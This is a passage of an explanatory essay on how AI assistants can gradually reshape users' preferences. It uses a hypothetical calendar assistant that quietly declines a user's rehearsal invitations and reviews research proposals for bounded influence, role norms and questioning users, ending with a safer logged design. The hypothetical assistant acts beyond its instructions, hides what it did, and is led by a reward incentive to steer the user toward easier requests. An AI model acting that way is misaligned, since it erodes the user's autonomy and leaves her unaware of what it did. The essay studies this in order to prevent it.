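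The model's response may be defensible, since the user had asked repeatedly and an adult who wants a straight opinion may be entitled to one. The experts who checked some of the marking didn't always agree with each other, although the automated judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. The failure rates come from stress tests, so they don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also stress that passing a test for supporting agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. They tested the models without the memory and other features of finished products. An assistant could do well in all of these conversations and still decline Nadia's invitations in the background.

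## Choose a design that leaves room for revision

A developer who wants to prevent this has to decide what the assistant should do when Nadia's wishes in June don't match what she told it in January. If it always follows her latest wish, it will go along with any change, including one it caused, but if it sticks to the January wish, it will hold her to it even when she has changed her mind. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the *Anchoring Problem* when discussing AI advisers that help people live by their own values instead of by a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism.

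### Following the user or holding her to her word

Lang's adviser keeps two models of its user. One describes her as she is, and the other the person she would like to become, whom Lang calls her *aspirational self*. The adviser builds both from what she tells it and from records of what she does, because people can be wrong about themselves and records are easy to misread. It then gives the advice it expects to bring her closer to her aspirations. For example, if a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked, the adviser takes into account that she hopes to give up meat again.

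She may reply that she doesn't recognise herself in this description. Lang offers three explanations: the adviser has misunderstood her, her values have changed, or she still holds her old values and is making excuses. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but people can use either as an excuse. The adviser therefore reasons with her, asking what she used to think, how she felt when she heard the advice, and whether she has ever lived up to something equally demanding. She has to explain why the adviser should believe she holds her new values, but she doesn't have to defend the values themselves. The adviser can't veto her decision, but it can refuse to update its models until she gives it a reason. It asks more of her when the change is more abrupt, important and poorly explained.

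This would protect Nadia from having one bad evening mistaken for a new outlook, but it is poorly suited to detecting an assistant's slow influence. If her weight on music falls from 50% to 25% over a year, the drop is about two percentage points a month, and each month she can truthfully say that she was tired. Lang's adviser asks least about small changes like these, which have an obvious motive. It would do better to compare her weights in December with those in January as well as those in November.

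Lang's three explanations also omit the possibility that the adviser really has changed the user's values. The adviser would then record a genuine change and start helping her live by it. He discusses this danger separately, noting that a user who trusts the adviser too much may accept a false description of herself and then grow into it. He suggests that by default the adviser should stick to facts and state them with as little bias as possible. That is sensible for an adviser, but the assistant in version B did its damage by answering other people's messages.

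### Limits on how far an assistant may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem in the engineering sense. They think an assistant will influence its user's preferences whatever the developer does, so the developer's job is to keep that influence within limits. Like Carroll and colleagues, they model preferences as a state θ that changes over time, but they track the user's beliefs, b, separately. They also separate the assistant's actions from the structure of the interaction, such as menus and wording, which designers set. In version B, for example, the assistant learned to decline invitations, but a designer decided not to show Nadia a list of them.

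They let an assistant pursue a user's well-being only in ways that meet five conditions. In the table, τ is the history of the interaction up to time T, E is an expected value, and each ε is a tolerance that someone has to choose.

| Condition | Statement | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε. D measures how far her momentary wants, goals, commitments and values recommend different actions in situation s, and γ can discount later conflict. | Probably meets it. Rest and music conflict less as she loses interest in music. |
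| Reflective endorsement | D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε′. Here D is her dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by her final preferences. | Meets it if she has no regrets in December. |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t. Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under a baseline. | Breaks it if the limits are tight enough. |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error in bₜ₊₁] ≤ error in bₜ, for every factual belief that shapes her preferences. | Breaks it. She comes to believe that nobody asks her to play. |
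| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula. The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her options. | Breaks it. The quartet replaces her. |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective that favoured converting Bob, because an assistant can meet it by changing the user whose endorsement it needs. Bounded influence doesn't depend on the user's approval, but the formula doesn't quite do what Kanwal and Tran want. They mean δ to limit the speed of change, yet Δ(t) measures the whole gap at time t rather than the latest addition to it. Suppose the assistant lowers Nadia's weight on music by 0.05 in the first month and then has no further effect. A δ of 0.05 allows the sudden drop, but the sum grows by another 0.05 every month, so a budget of B = 1 runs out after 20 months even though the assistant has changed nothing since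 the first. Limiting the increase in the gap from one month to the next would be closer to their aim.

The formula also compares averages, so if an assistant were equally likely to make Nadia obsessed with music or indifferent to it, her expected preferences might not change.

Kanwal and Tran present the conditions as a sketch and leave the measures, tolerances and baseline open. They suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor instead of no intervention, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline doesn't work for people who are already addicted. Developers can't yet implement most of the conditions, but they can check epistemic integrity by asking users what they think the assistant has been doing and comparing their answers with its records. This check doesn't require measuring preferences, and it could have exposed version B within weeks.

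### Rules for the job of assisting

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They identify four theses behind most work on alignment:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
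- An AI system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

The third thesis is the one that matters for Nadia. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade price against quality. Over a longer period, a person's preferences can change without becoming better informed, and the thesis has no rule for choosing between the old preferences and the new ones.

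Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an incentive that closely fits her case. Suppose an assistant earns reward for carrying out whatever instruction is in force, and the rewards add up across instructions. It then gains by getting its user to ask for easier things, and keeping someone's evenings free is much easier than helping her prepare for a concert. One remedy would be an assistant that ranks the ways of carrying out an instruction but doesn't rank the instructions themselves, so that it gains nothing by steering her from one to another. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

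Their main proposal is to align an assistant with norms for its role. They note that raters in preference training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it, so the same methods can teach a standard of good assistance. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants, or that a preference in one context holds in another. It doesn't pretend to know which option is best in a hard choice. It respects the values behind the user's requests and lets them develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people too.

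The caution about contexts alone would have prevented version B, since someone who wants a quiet evening after work may still want to play on Thursday. A rule that lets values develop in acceptable ways is harder to write, because philosophers disagree about how to tell which changes are objectionable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should settle the norms collectively.

For now, developers write their own. Anthropic trains its model Claude with *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and addresses flattery. Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear can be a way to care for them, provided it isn't harsh. She adds that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

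OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users. One reason it gives is the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. The February 2025 Model Spec also said the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and could push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. These principles would support an assistant that asked Nadia about the rehearsals. But following instructions doesn't by itself rule out version B, because she did ask for easy evenings.

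Such documents are evidence of what a company intends. Anthropic admits Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution and promises to be open about the differences. It also expects that explaining its reasons will make good values more likely to take hold in training, but this is a prediction, not a result. In the stress tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the model that told a simulated user to turn down a job came from OpenAI. An assessor should ask for tests of the finished product, including what it does when nobody is chatting with it.

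### Asking instead of nudging

A developer could try to protect Nadia with a *nudge*, which changes what people do without changing the options open to them. For instance, the assistant could accept one rehearsal a month by default and let her cancel. Koralus argues against personalised nudges in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). If every user gets a different nudge, people have no shared experience to complain about. A nudge also relies on somebody's idea of how the world works, and people who are used to being steered get less practice at adapting when that idea goes out of date.

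Koralus would have an assistant behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions and then lets them disagree with the tutor. The aim is *erotetic equilibrium*, a state in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. She doesn't have to actually consider them all. Someone who has stocked his fridge with care can eat what he finds there without further thought, but if it contains mostly cake and champagne, he will probably make choices that he wouldn't defend later. The range also doesn't need to include every possible question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether the people at another table would be better company.

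Questions can also be used to manipulate people. In another of Koralus's examples, a man in a hurry opens a food delivery app and is asked whether he has seen what's most popular today. He worries about missing out and orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. Koralus thinks a question respects autonomy if it helps the person reach a judgement that would survive further questions.

This test can fail when an assistant has had a year to influence someone. Nadia's wish to stay in might survive every question anyone asked her in December, however she came to have it. The result also depends on which questions are asked. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own view guides which questions a student explores, and the coding agent swayed the analysts who worked with it largely through its suggestions about what to measure. Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably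 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories as an early sign that autonomy-preserving systems are feasible. The experiment is good evidence that dialogue changes minds, but weaker evidence that people's new views are their own.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of getting models to leave more of the judgement to the user. One adds a note to the request, for example saying that the user wants to figure the matter out herself. The other retrains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one without a verdict. Both made verdicts significantly less common. Telling models to consider users' long-term goals wasn't enough. When the models had to infer the user's goal, the three commercial ones inferred that she wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the four smaller open models.

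In a test with 198 participants, those asked for their immediate preference chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. Those asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time, which is higher than the first group but not distinguishable from chance. A reward model gave lower scores to the models that left most to the user, so a developer who trains on immediate preferences may well train the new behaviour away. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether anyone went on to think more independently.

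Users can change their habits by asking for options or perspectives instead of a decision. Of the 19 data donors who planned to treat AI less as an oracle, 16 wanted to change how they make decisions and three wanted to change how they use the model, for instance by having it ask them more questions. The study ended before they could do either.

### Showing people how they use an assistant

Those donors made their plans after seeing a report on their own conversations, and a commercial product now includes a similar report. On 9 July, Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced a tool that summarises up to a year of a user's chats by topic, type of task and time of day. It occasionally asks a question, such as what the user wants to keep doing herself even if Claude is faster, and offers to discuss it. Users can also set quiet hours and break reminders,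 and can dismiss both. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the concern behind the tool to earlier worries about social media, with even more intimate data involved.

The tool might help someone notice that she asks Claude about her marriage every night, but it would do less for Nadia. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the report leaves out Claude Cowork and Claude Code, where Claude carries out tasks, although the July announcement promised to add Cowork soon. If Nadia's assistant had the same gap, her report could mention a chat about easy evenings and omit fifty declined invitations. Claude also generates a report only when the user opens the page, and a contented user has little reason to open it. If she wants to discuss what she finds, the tool offers her a conversation with the same assistant whose influence is in question.

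Anthropic developed its approach to sensitive topics with outside experts on digital well-being, and the report excludes incognito chats and conversations linked to health services. The announcement contains no evidence that the tool changes what people do. A useful test would be to show the report to a random half of willing users and compare the two groups' habits three months later.

### What the protection costs

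| Design | Main cost | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning changes in the user's values | She has to explain herself | The change is slow, or the assistant caused it |
| Limiting influence on preferences | The developer needs repeated measurements and a comparison group | The limits are loose or the baseline is wrong |
| Training on norms for the role | People have to agree on the norms | Another part of the training rewards breaking them |
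| Asking questions like a tutor | The user's time and attention | The choice of questions steers her |
| Giving fewer verdicts | Lower immediate ratings | She needed an answer |
| Reporting on use | Little, apart from some privacy | She doesn't read it, or it omits what the assistant did |

Some people reasonably want to delegate. When Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 donors how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help and 6 towards being told what to do. One donor felt overwhelmed by decisions and wanted something else to take care of them. If Nadia has a demanding job and a sick father, handing over her calendar may be very sensible. Autonomy requires her to know roughly what she has handed over and to be able to take it back, but not to make every choice herself.

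Being questioned can also be unpleasant. A woman who has left her church may have already explained why to her mother and not want to explain it again to her calendar assistant. Lang's approach suits someone who has hired an adviser to hold her to her ambitions, but it is too demanding for people who just want their messages answered. It also requires users to be good at introspection, and Lang leaves for later work how to design advisers for people with little self-insight.

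Competition may also discourage developers from building agents that question their users. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that confronted them with gruesome health warnings they disliked. He means this as an objection to nudges, but people may not buy a nagging tutor either. He hopes that a marketplace of agents will encourage better ones, yet customers may choose the agent that agrees with them. The 46% found by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the competitive disadvantage may be modest for a single answer, though irritation could build up over months. A developer therefore has good reason to save questions for decisions that are hard to reverse and to use a log for everything else, since a log doesn't interrupt the user.

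### Nadia's assistant, rewritten

The following design combines the cheaper parts of these proposals. Nobody has tested the combination, and its numbers are starting points for a trial.

The developer first changes the training so that the assistant can learn from Nadia's ratings how to word a message or when to interrupt her, but not whether to decline an invitation. It can decline only the kinds of invitation that she has told it to decline. This change matters most because it removes the incentive behind version B.

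When Nadia asks for easy evenings in January, the assistant asks whether that includes rehearsals. If she doesn't answer, it leaves the rehearsal invitations in her inbox. If she says yes, it stores her exact words with the date, and the instruction lapses after three months unless she renews it. Storing instructions separately is practical because Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude's memory has consisted of individual, categorised entries since July. The assistant keeps its own guesses, such as "seems to be losing interest in music", separate from what she said, so she can delete them or leave them behind if she moves to another assistant.

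For each invitation that it handles, the assistant makes a log entry like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Invitation | Quartet rehearsal, Thursday 12 February, 7 p.m. |
| Action | Declined on 9 February |
| Instruction relied on | "Keep my evenings easy", 6 January; Nadia confirmed that this includes rehearsals |
| Did Nadia see it first? | No |
| What the assistant told her | Listed it in the February summary |
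| Can she still go? | Yes, if she replies by Wednesday |

The log doesn't record her mood or any guesses about her motives. She can delete entries, and the developer can't read them without her permission. Once a month she gets a summary that takes less than a minute to read.

The assistant raises a declined option with her again when it has declined the same kind of invitation three times, when the instruction is about to lapse, or when somebody warns that the option is about to disappear. If the quartet writes that it will look for another cellist, the assistant tells her that day. With weekly rehearsals, the third refusal comes within a month, when she probably still wants to play. Over a year she would get about six questions: the one in January, one after the third refusal, three renewals and perhaps one warning. That seems bearable for someone who receives fifty invitations.

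The wording should give her the facts and make each answer equally easy. The assistant might ask, "I've declined three rehearsals since 6 January because you asked for easy evenings. The next is on Thursday at seven. Should I decline it, accept it or leave it to you?" She can reply with one tap and needn't give a reason. The assistant shouldn't remind her how much she used to love the cello, or remark that she has had a long week. The developer varies the order of the answers to check whether the order affects what people choose.

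When the assistant stops asking depends on what she has told it. In version A, where she wanted help to give up the cello, it never raises rehearsals unless she does. In version C, it stops asking for a year after she has personally refused two invitations, unless something important changes, such as the quartet deciding to replace her. Any user can also turn off all the questions at once. The assistant then follows the user's instructions and keeps the log in case the user wants it later.

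The developer should decide in advance what would count as failure. If the assistant has declined even one invitation without a matching instruction, it has broken its main rule, and searching the logs is enough to find this. The developer should also ask a sample of users what the assistant has been declining for them. If most don't know, the summaries aren't working. If people who see "decline it" first choose it much more often than people who see it last, the order of the options is influencing their choice.

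The developer can test whether the new design protects people's wants by adding it to the year-long trial as another group of 400. Suppose the December acceptance rates are again 48% with the old assistant and 68% with the one that forwards everything, and the new design gets 62%. That is 14 points above the old assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. It is 6 points below the assistant that forwards everything, with an interval from about −1 to 13, so the new design may still be putting some people off. A rate of 78% would also be worrying, because it would suggest that the questions were pushing people towards their hobbies.

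The same comparison is the only part of the design that could detect whether pleasant evenings are crowding out the cello. As before, the developer must count people who left, since the questions may have driven them to a product that challenges them less. If the new design fails these checks, the developer can fall back on a simpler one, in which the assistant leaves every invitation in Nadia's inbox and she answers them herself.
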